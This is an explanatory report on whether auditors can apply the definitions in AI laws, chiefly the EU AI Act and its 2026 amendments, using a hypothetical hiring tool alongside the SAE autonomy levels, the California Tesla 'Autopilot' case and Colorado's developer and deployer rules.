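# Can auditors apply the definitions in AI laws and standards?

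## What an auditor needs from a legal definition

AI laws attach duties to defined terms. A company that sells a "high-risk" system has to test and document it, a company that only uses one has fewer obligations, and most of these duties don't apply to systems outside the category. An auditor has to decide which terms fit a real product. Here, "auditor" means anyone who checks a system or an organisation against stated requirements, whether a public inspector, a certification body or a private firm. The best-known of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024.

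Suppose that an inspector in an EU country turns to a hiring tool. A software company sells it to a supermarket chain. The tool reads CVs and application forms, gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100, and shows the recruiter a list in score order. The software company built it on a language model that it licenses from another firm. The chain has set it to weigh weekend availability heavily, and an update in March changed how it treats gaps in employment. Before the inspector can tell whether anyone has broken the law, five questions need answers:

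1. Is the tool an AI system, or ordinary software that adds up points?
2. Who is responsible for it? The software company looks like the provider (whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) and the chain like the deployer (whoever uses it professionally), but the chain has altered the settings.
3. Is it high-risk under the Act?
4. Can the recruiter really overrule the ranking, or does the recruiter just click through it?
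5. Has the tool changed so much since its last assessment that it needs a new one?

The inspector has to decide first whether the tool is an AI system. If it is not, the Act does not apply and the inspection ends, however badly the tool treats applicants.

### The AI Act and its dates

The Act sorts systems mostly by purpose. It bans a short list of practices. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which come in two groups: AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements, before anyone buys or uses it. Separate chapters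 cover transparency (labelling synthetic images, for instance) and general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems.

The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date EU lawmakers postponed them, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on EUR-Lex. Its preamble blames late technical standards and member states that were late in setting up their authorities. The main dates are now these:

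| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and most of the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The general start date for the rest of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

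*AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on makers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2026. But no inspector can enforce the high-risk duties for the hiring tool for another year, so everything known about how these terms work in practice comes from drafts, studies and older laws.

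The Act may not apply to the tool even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, this grace period applies by type and model, so once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same design get the same grace period. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The answer to the inspector's fifth question, whether the tool has changed, can therefore determine whether the third and fourth have any legal consequence.

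### Who does the checking, and what they can demand

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by who hires them. Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. External auditors are independent, but the organisation pays them under a contract that usually sets the audit's scope. Third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, have no such tie. This scheme helps in judging an auditor's independence, but less in judging what evidence it can obtain, because the law gives very different powers to auditors in the same category.

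The inspector in the example works for a market surveillance authority, the national public body that enforces the AI Act. Its general powers come from an older product safety law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 (EUR-Lex, 2024). Article 14(4) of that law lists the minimum powers every member state must grant, though a state may require a court's approval before the authority uses them. The authority can demand documents, technical specifications and data. It can arrive unannounced, enter business premises, and buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. It can also order a product off the market and impose penalties.

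Article 74 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 74* page gives as amended in July 2026, applies all this to AI systems and to deployers as well as providers. Providers of high-risk systems must also give the authority full access to documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as the authority's tasks require. The authority can get source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to judge conformity with the high-risk requirements, and shows that tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

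The added rights cover high-risk systems, and whether the hiring tool is high-risk may be what is in dispute. Until the inspector settles that, it is safer to rely on the general power to demand documents and take samples. That power is enough to get the sales contract, the user manual, a working copy of the tool, and the supermarket chain's own records of what recruiters did with the rankings.

Which authority inspects a system also depends on a definition. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, alone oversees most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both the model and the system. If the software company had trained its own language model, its file would have gone to the AI Office. That office has the powers of a national authority and can also order a company to explain its system, question staff during an inspection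 and require the company to keep data.

A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The provider chooses it and applies to it, so it resembles an external auditor in Cen and Alur's scheme, but its powers come from statute. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body can see the data sets, visit the premises where development happens and require more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model and its parameters. It cannot fine anyone, but it can refuse the certificate. A notified body would not assess the hiring tool, because only biometric systems among the uses listed in Annex III currently go to notified bodies. The provider of a recruitment tool assesses its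 own product.

Private auditors get only the access their contract grants, even where a law requires the audit, as New York City's hiring law does. Cen and Alur argue that the minimum should be black-box access, meaning that the auditor can submit inputs of its own choosing and record the outputs. This would let an auditor learn a lot about a ranking tool without seeing any code, for example by submitting two CVs that differ only in a name or a career break and comparing the scores. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box testing cannot establish what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. It also cannot show whether the supermarket's recruiters read past the tenth name.

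Public audit offices, such as the US Government Accountability Office or the Netherlands Court of Audit, examine how government bodies spend money and do their work. If a ministry bought the hiring tool, such an office could normally ask for the ministry's contract, settings and hiring records. Its access to the software company's files would depend on national law and what the ministry had negotiated. These offices generally report to a parliament and do not fine companies.

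### Rules and standards

All of these auditors depend on a choice that lawmakers made earlier. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, describes it as a question of timing. With a rule, lawmakers fix the content before anyone acts. With a standard, an adjudicator supplies the content afterwards, case by case. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and drivers learn what it means when a judge decides that 80 in fog was too fast. (This is the legal theorist's sense of the word. The "harmonised standards" that European standards bodies are writing for the AI Act are technical documents, and many of their clauses will work as rules.)

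Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to study the subject in advance. Standards cost more to use, both for people working out how to behave and for whoever judges them later. Put as arithmetic, let a rule cost *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and let a standard cost *S* and *s*, with *R* larger than *S* and *s* larger than *r*. Over *n* applications the rule is cheaper when

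*n*(*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*.

The number *n* is easy to underestimate because it includes every firm that has to classify its own product as well as every inspection. If 2,000 vendors each spend an extra €5,000 on lawyers to interpret one vague term, the total is €10 million, which would pay for a great deal of careful drafting. Kaplow adds that when firms can find out cheaply how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that gets its content only after they have acted.

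Kaplow distinguishes whether a law is a rule or a standard from how detailed it is. A rule can be intricate, and a standard can be one word or a page of factors to weigh. The common complaint that rules cover the wrong things is therefore partly about crudeness. For example, a law covering "any software that ranks applicants" would include a spreadsheet sorted by exam mark but miss a tool that writes a glowing or lukewarm paragraph about each candidate. If regulators answer requests for "more detail" with a longer list of factors, an inspector may be just as unsure as before unless someone has decided in advance how to weigh them.

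When technology changes quickly, lawmakers have a reason to prefer broad standards to specific rules, since a rule written in 2021 might describe products that no longer exist. But someone still has to decide what a standard requires, and under the AI Act the provider is usually the first to do so, when it classifies and assesses its own system.

### Three tests for a definition

A definition is operable if different auditors, using evidence they can obtain, would reach the same result when they apply it to the same facts. Three tests help distinguish the ways a definition can fall short of this.

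An auditor needs to be able to obtain evidence that a definition is met, which is hard for human oversight. The Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) points out that this is a capability, while a regulator can observe procedure, meaning that the company assigned someone and that person attended a training course. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the observation holds up. The supermarket chain can produce a signed training certificate for a recruiter who has never departed from the ranking. To get further, the inspector needs an audit criterion, which is a statement specific enough to check against evidence. "Recruiters can reject the tool's order" is too general. The inspector could instead check the statement "In the last 200 vacancies, recruiters interviewed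 at least one applicant from outside the tool's top ten", although someone still has to argue that it captures what the law is meant to ensure.

Would two auditors agree? This one can be measured. Give two inspectors the same 100 files and have each, working alone, mark every system as high-risk or not. Say the results look like this:

| | Inspector B: high-risk | Inspector B: not high-risk | Total |
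|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A: high-risk | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Inspector A: not high-risk | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 files out of 100, which sounds respectable. But two people who handed out 30 "high-risk" labels each at random would also agree quite often. Both would say yes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so chance alone gives 58%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was available:

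κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call 0.52 "moderate", though that label is only a convention. The disagreement looks worse to a single firm, because Inspector B would clear 10 of the 30 systems that Inspector A marks as high-risk.

Raw agreement is most misleading when the category is rare. If each inspector marks only 5 of 100 systems and they overlap on just one, they agree on 92 files, but kappa drops to about 0.16. Kappa does not show which inspector is right, and a low value does not by itself mean that the definition is at fault. One way to find the cause is to run the exercise twice, first with identical files and then with each inspector gathering evidence independently. If agreement falls sharply only in the second round, the problem is access to evidence.

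Disagreement over whether a product complies has legal effects in the EU. Under Regulation 2019/1020, once one country's authority decides that a product does not comply, authorities in other EU countries must presume the same, unless one of them has investigated and concluded the opposite. An authority must also give the company at least ten working days to respond to an order, except in urgent cases. It must state the exact grounds for the order, so an impression that a system is high-risk is not enough.

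The third test is whether the firm could change the answer by redescribing the system without changing what it does. Much of the AI Act depends on intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. There is a decent argument for this, since only the provider can state a purpose before the first sale, and anyone can collect advertising as evidence. Intended purpose may do very well on the first two tests, because if both inspectors copy the purpose from the same brochure, kappa will be 1. It can still fail the third, because the software company could change "ranks candidates" to "organises applications" without changing the list the recruiter sees.

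The amended definition of a "safety component", which helps to decide when AI in a regulated product is high-risk, has two alternative criteria. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, and the preamble leaves it to the provider to determine whether safety is the purpose. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. For example, a manufacturer of software that monitors lift doors could perhaps escape the first criterion by relabelling the software as a convenience feature. The second criterion does not depend on the label, because an engineer can switch the software off and test whether the doors would close on someone's arm. This test requires a rig and an afternoon, while an auditor can check the first criterion by reading the manual.

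## Deciding whether a system is AI and how autonomous it is

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system in one sentence of about fifty words. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break that sentence into seven elements. An inspector could check the hiring tool against each element, but most would rule out almost nothing.

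A system has to be "machine-based". The Commission counts quantum and even biological computers as machines, so this element excludes little beyond manual work, such as a recruiter using a paper checklist. The system must also have "explicit or implicit objectives". People can deduce an implicit objective from how a system behaves, so any program with a use probably has one. The outputs can include predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, but the words "such as" leave the list open. The outputs must also be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The Commission includes data flows among virtual environments, so adding a number to a database is probably enough.

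Adaptiveness means that the system keeps learning while in use. The definition covers systems that "may" do this, and the Commission reads "may" as making adaptiveness optional. A system that learns nothing after its sale can still be AI, so this element doesn't exclude any system.

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets no explicit minimum. The Commission excludes only systems designed to run entirely under manual human control. A system is independent enough if a person types in the inputs and the machine produces an output that nobody specified exactly. On this reading, payroll software would qualify, and arguably so would a pocket calculator. The Commission adds that a system's capacity to infer is what brings about its autonomy, so whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on the one remaining element, whether it "infers".

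### What "infers" excludes

Under Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system can infer through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based methods. The latter draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The recital excludes from the definition of AI systems that run only on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer mainly to the building phase, so an inspector has to find out how developers built a tool as well as what it does.

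The guidelines then exclude some simple techniques:

- methods that speed up or approximate established mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead using a hand-written scoring formula
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

The chess example is awkward, because the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI.

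Suppose the supermarket chain is choosing between three tools. In the first, the head of personnel decides that a year of shop work earns an applicant 10 points, weekend availability 20 and a forklift licence 5. A program adds up the points and sorts the list. This is not an AI system, and most inspectors would likely agree, since it looks like basic data processing. It does resemble an expert system, which the Commission counts as AI. Experts write the rules for expert systems too, and the Commission lists "sorting" and "matching" among the operations these systems use. The best way to tell the two apart is probably to check whether the program chains rules together to reach conclusions that nobody entered, as an early medical expert system did when it went from symptoms to a diagnosis. The points program doesn't chain rules together, because it only adds up points and sorts applicants.

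The second tool uses logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The vendor takes records of, say, 5,000 past employees, labelled by whether they stayed for a year, and software finds the weights that fit them best. For each new applicant the tool calculates

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), with *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, each *b* is a fitted weight, and *p* is the estimated chance that the applicant will stay. The model matches the European Commission's description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and applies the result to new cases. Yet the Commission's guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression methods" in a passage about systems that fall outside the definition because they can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The Commission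 writes that one sign of this is that people have used a system in an established way for many years. A vendor could use this passage to argue that its regression model falls outside the definition.

The narrower reading of the passage is better. The passage concerns systems that improve optimisation, and its examples, weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, have little in common with choosing cashiers. Lenders have also long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and the Act lists creditworthiness checks as high-risk, so excluding all logistic regression would remove many of the systems lawmakers meant to cover. But the guidelines also exclude any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The examples there are mostly averages, and the Commission gives no figure for how much better than an average a system must perform to avoid the exclusion.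 Two competent inspectors could therefore disagree about the second tool and both find support in the guidelines.

The first two tools can end up as the same program. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.98 for a year of shop work, 2.03 for weekend availability and 0.51 for the forklift licence. If the vendor multiplies them by ten and rounds, the result is a table of 10, 20 and 5 points, the same values the head of personnel made up. Because it matters how a tool was built, the fitted table may be AI while the invented one is not, and black-box testing can't tell them apart. The inspector needs the development records, such as a dated memo in which somebody chose the points, or the script that calculated them. The special right to see training data won't help while it is unsettled whether the tool is AI.

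The third tool is a language-model agent, a system that plans a task and carries out the steps with outside software. It reads applications, emails candidates and books interviews. There is little doubt that it counts as AI. The Commission uses language models as an example of machine learning, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent meets every element of Article 3(1), though it notes that the Act has no legal definition of "agent". An agent that waits for a recruiter's click before each email and one that sends 400 rejections overnight both fit the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". The difference doesn't decide which of them is high-risk either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that this depends mainly on intended use. Under the guidelines, a system's degree of autonomy matters mainly later, when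 the provider plans human oversight and risk controls.

One decent argument for such a wide definition is that including a harmless program costs its maker very little, since the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Recruitment tools, however, are on the high-risk list, and the cheapest way for a vendor of one to avoid the Act is to argue that the product isn't AI. The guidelines are least clear about the simple statistical tools for which that argument is plausible. The law firm Reed Smith, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, complains that the guidelines lack the practical "grip" organisations need to assess their position with legal certainty. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

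### Where the model ends and the system begins

The original hiring tool runs on another firm's language model. The Act has one set of duties for makers of general-purpose models and another for providers of systems, but the Commission's guidelines do not address the difference between a model and a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of those 43 describe a model only by its relation to a system, or cover a special type, such as the general-purpose model, without defining "AI model" itself.

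For neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) and its trained parameters (the numbers set by training). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs. On these definitions, the hiring system includes the code that extracts text from a CV, the standing instruction to favour weekend availability, and the screen that shows the ranked list. If the March update only rewrote an instruction about employment gaps, it changed the system but not the model. If the company retrained the model on past hiring decisions, it changed both. An engineer can check whether the parameters changed by comparing digital fingerprints of the parameter file from February and April. If the model runs on another firm's servers, the inspector will need that firm's version records.

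Companies and courts have already argued over this boundary. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court held the developer of the AlienChat app responsible for obscene output, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because the app's components had drawn it out. Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database of faces. The company kept operating in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, which Sun and colleagues accept was mainly because privacy laws differ. A better definition would probably not have changed that outcome. It would help more with routine questions like the one about the March update, where two engineers with the same files should reach the same answer.

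### Scales of autonomy

Vehicle regulators have a much more detailed vocabulary for autonomy. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", who takes over when something fails, and whether the system works only in certain conditions. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines the dynamic driving task in its *Order to Adopt* as the real-time work of driving in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

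| SAE level | Division of work | What an inspector would observe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the sustained driving | The car may warn or brake briefly, but it doesn't hold its lane or speed |
| 1 | The car steers or controls speed | One of the two continues when the driver lets go |
| 2 | The car does both, and the driver watches the road | Both continue, but the instructions require constant supervision and the driver must catch the car's mistakes |
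| 3 | The car does the whole driving task in set conditions, and the driver takes over on request | The instructions let the driver look away, and the car asks for help when it needs it |
| 4 | The car also handles failures itself, in set conditions | When nobody responds, the car brings itself to a safe stop |
| 5 | The car does all this wherever a person could drive | The design documents set no limits on road, weather or time of day |

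An inspector can settle much of this on a test track. Levels 2 and 3 are harder to tell apart, because a car at either level may steer itself smoothly down the same road. They differ in whether a person has to be watching, and the evidence for that comes from the manual, the driver-monitoring alerts and what happens at the system's limits. No finite number of test drives can show that a car works everywhere, as Level 5 requires.

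For AI agents, Gardhouse and colleagues cite *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), in which Kevin Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. An inspector would look for these roles in activity logs:

| User's role | What the logs of a hiring agent would show |
|---|---|
| Operator | The recruiter directs the work, and the agent acts only when told to |
| Collaborator | Recruiter and agent both draft and edit, and either can take over a step |
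| Consultant | The agent leads and stops to ask for the recruiter's preferences |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step, such as a rejection, and then requests consent |
| Observer | The agent finishes the job, and the recruiter can only watch or stop it |

An AI agent's autonomy level can change with a single setting, unlike a car's, which describes a feature as the manufacturer designed it. The same hiring software might need human approval to reject applicants at one supermarket chain but not at another, or it might book interviews on its own but need approval to send an offer. An inspector therefore has to examine the chain's own installation, action by action, because the vendor's demonstration may run on different settings. Logs can show that a recruiter clicked "approve" 400 times in ten minutes, but not whether the recruiter read anything.

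### The Tesla "Autopilot" case

California has used the SAE levels in law and applied them in its dispute with Tesla. The state treats a vehicle as autonomous only at Level 3 or above. Section 24011.5 of the California Vehicle Code, passed in 2022, bars manufacturers from naming a Level 2 feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the feature lets the car function as an autonomous vehicle.

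From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences in November 2023. In its trial brief, summarised in *Tesla Faces License Suspension in California for Allegedly Misleading Autopilot Ads* (Agraz, 2025), the DMV classed the features as Level 2 and relied on section 24011.5 and broader bans on misleading advertising. It argued that disclaimers elsewhere could not correct a misleading name. Agraz expected Tesla to reply that the statutes were unconstitutional or that its disclosures were sufficient, neither of which is a challenge to the Level 2 classification.

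After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December, the California DMV adopted the judge's findings and concluded that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading and violated state law, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The announcement doesn't name the section Tesla violated. The DMV reduced the penalty by permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would start. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

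Tesla avoided the suspension. The California DMV confirmed on 17 February 2026 that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). But Tesla had sued four days earlier (Carscoops, *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway*, 2026), asking a Los Angeles court to vacate the order (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). The court does not seem to have issued a judgment yet.

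The SAE scale gave the DMV a clear test, since these were Level 2 features and the state's threshold was Level 3. Deciding what customers would take a name to mean was harder. Electrek reports that, after considering surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims, the judge found "Autopilot" misleadingly ambiguous, though not "unambiguously false". This part of the law is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and an adjudicator applied it to these two names more than four years after the first advertisements. The violation was the label, so Tesla could comply by changing it, and the DMV did not order any change to how the cars drive.

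The case did not test what happens when a manufacturer calls a system Level 2 and a regulator thinks it is Level 3. The rules California adopted in April 2026 partly address this. The California DMV defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring in the conditions it was designed for, or that was designed with that goal. To classify a car, the department may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage. A company testing an autonomous car can't take it out of the category by putting a person inside to monitor it. The definition sets no limit on how often a car can need rescuing and still count as capable of driving unmonitored. A car that needs rescuing every 50 kilometres is plainly not capable of it, and one that needs rescuing every 5 million kilometres presumably is, but inspectors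 could disagree about many cars in between.

Even so, "autonomous" works fairly well as a threshold in California, because the law names a task and sets the threshold by who performs and monitors it. The term can also work as a scale for AI agents if each level corresponds to a handover visible in the logs. It works as neither in Article 3(1), because the EU definition names no task and sets no minimum level of autonomy. To find out how autonomous the hiring agent is, an inspector would do better to pick one action, such as sending a rejection, and check whether the agent can complete it before a recruiter confirms.

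## Deciding who is the provider and who is the deployer

If the hiring tool is an AI system, the inspector must work out which company to write to. Under the AI Act, most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on the provider, which also has to register the system in an EU database. A deployer mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. If the inspector asks the supermarket chain for technical documentation, the chain can correctly reply that it never had to write any, unless something it did made it the provider.

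Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system "under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that builds an AI tool only for its own HR department is both provider and deployer.

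Under Article 25(1), a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party can also become the provider of a system that somebody else made. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways this can happen. The company:

- (a) puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service
- (b) makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
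- (c) changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the 2026 amendments state that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to provide any of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

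### Names and logos

Route (a) takes no technical skill. If the chain puts its own brand on the software company's tool, it can become the provider of a system whose code it has never seen. The supermarket's role would vary with the arrangement, assuming the tool is high-risk:

| What the chain does | Its role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool under the software company's name | Deployer | Licence agreement, login screen |
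| Puts its own brand on the tool and uses it | Provider and deployer, unless a contract leaves the provider's duties elsewhere | Screenshots, trademark register, the whole contract |
| Pays a contractor to build a tool and uses it under the chain's name | Provider and deployer | Development contract, launch notice to staff |
| Gives that tool free to independently owned franchise shops | Provider, with each shop a deployer | Franchise agreement, list of user accounts |

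The exception for contracts complicates what looks like the simplest test in the Act. Applicants may see only the supermarket's logo while a contract leaves the duties with the software company, so an auditor can't tell from a screenshot who has them. The draft guidelines also don't settle how much branding makes a company the provider. If the supermarket's logo is at the top of its careers page and "powered by" and the software company's name are in small type below, two inspectors could disagree about whose name is on the system.

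### Changes of purpose

Route (c) is harder to check because a company can change a system's purpose without modifying the system. Schnurr (2026) works through three hypothetical cases, since there are no real ones yet, in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank.

In one case, a company licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chatbot a job description, a batch of CVs and a prewritten prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under route (c), even if it has not changed the chatbot. The prompt template would be good evidence, since someone at the company had to write the instruction to rank candidates, and the records of calls to the chatbot would show that the company used the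 template. The company is also the deployer if it ranks its own applicants, but if it sells the tool to a supermarket, the supermarket is the deployer.

The AI model and the product built on it may come from one company or two. A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), contrasts OpenAI, which makes both the GPT models and ChatGPT, with Microsoft, whose Copilot uses OpenAI's model. A company in Microsoft's position may not have full information about the model, so it may be unable to pass on what the recruiting company needs.

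The role of the chatbot's maker is less clear. Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the maker's advertising shows the chatbot comparing job applicants. If the chatbot was high-risk from the start, its maker should have completed a conformity assessment before selling it, and route (c) doesn't apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The recruiting company is probably still a provider, because it developed a new system and put it into service under its own name. The inspector would need dated copies of the maker's terms, usage policy and advertisements to determine the maker's role.

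The maker therefore has an incentive to exclude high-risk uses clearly, because doing so keeps its product out of the high-risk category and removes its duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer might then have to document a system whose inner workings it can't see. Schnurr notes that the maker might still have to help under a separate duty in Article 25(4). That duty requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will provide, and it has no matching exemption for suppliers who ruled out high-risk use. It is unclear whether it applies to them.

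Now suppose the company buys the chatbot as an office assistant for all its staff. HR employees still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. The company is a deployer of the assistant. Schnurr finds it much less clear whether it has also become the provider of a recruitment system. Chat logs would show what people typed, such as "summarise this CV" or "which three should I interview?" An HR manual that told staff to produce a comparison table before every shortlist would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the company, and not just one recruiter, chose this use.

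Even with perfect logs, the inspector would struggle to apply the definitions. A use outside the provider's stated purpose is "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if people could be expected to try it. So the same comparison table could be misuse by a deployer or part of a change of purpose that makes the company a provider. Neither definition sets the point at which misuse becomes a change of purpose.

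Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. The worry is fair, because a firm of twelve people shouldn't have to carry out a conformity assessment just because one manager pasted two CVs into an AI office assistant. (Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, was among the companies that gave the CERRE series support or input.) But a high threshold would let companies avoid a provider's duties. A company could cancel its contract for a specialised ranking tool, encourage staff to use the office assistant instead, and get much the same shortlists with nobody responsible for testing how the assistant ranks people.

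In the last case, the maker of the general-purpose system turns it into an agent by adding planning and the ability to use other software, and a customer connects it to systems across the organisation. Say a shop manager at the supermarket tells it to get the new branch staffed by June. The agent finds the applications folder, scores 80 applicants and drafts interview invitations for 12 of them. Its activity log would record the manager's instruction and each step that followed, and the access settings would show who let it into the folder.

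The chain is the deployer, since it uses the agent under its authority, and the agent's maker is the provider of the agent. It is much harder to say who, if anyone, is the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Route (c) applies only if somebody changed the intended purpose. The manager never mentioned ranking, the IT department only granted access, and the maker only added general abilities. Schnurr concludes that route (c) is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, so even a complete log might not identify the provider. Under the draft guidelines, a maker that failed to exclude recruitment consistently could already be the provider of a high-risk system. If it did exclude recruitment, the question stays open. Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

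### The missing guidelines

The Commission has promised guidance on these questions. In December 2025 it announced that the AI Office would write several sets of guidelines during 2026, including one on responsibilities along the value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission's list, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes separate guidelines on substantial modification. In a footnote to its May 2026 draft on high-risk classification, the Commission added that the value-chain guidelines would explain in more detail when each of the three routes in Article 25(1) applies.

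As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not seem to have published even a draft of the value-chain guidelines. It has published guidance on other duties, such as the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which appeared in July, shortly before the transparency duties began to apply. If the value-chain guidelines follow the same pattern, companies could be waiting until late 2027. That would be awkward for anyone negotiating a three-year software contract now, because the contract has to divide up duties that depend on who the provider is.

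### Developers, deployers and agents in the United States

Colorado distinguishes a "developer" from a "deployer". Its AI Act of 2024 defined a developer as a person doing business in the state who develops an AI system or "intentionally and substantially modifies" one, and a deployer as a person doing business there who deploys a high-risk system. Neither definition mentioned a name or trademark, so a supermarket in Denver that only put its logo on a vendor's tool would have remained a deployer.

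That law never took effect. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decision-making technology. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps the two roles. Developers must give deployers documentation on the technology's uses and limits. Deployers must tell people when they use the technology in important decisions such as hiring, and people who get an adverse decision can ask for human review.

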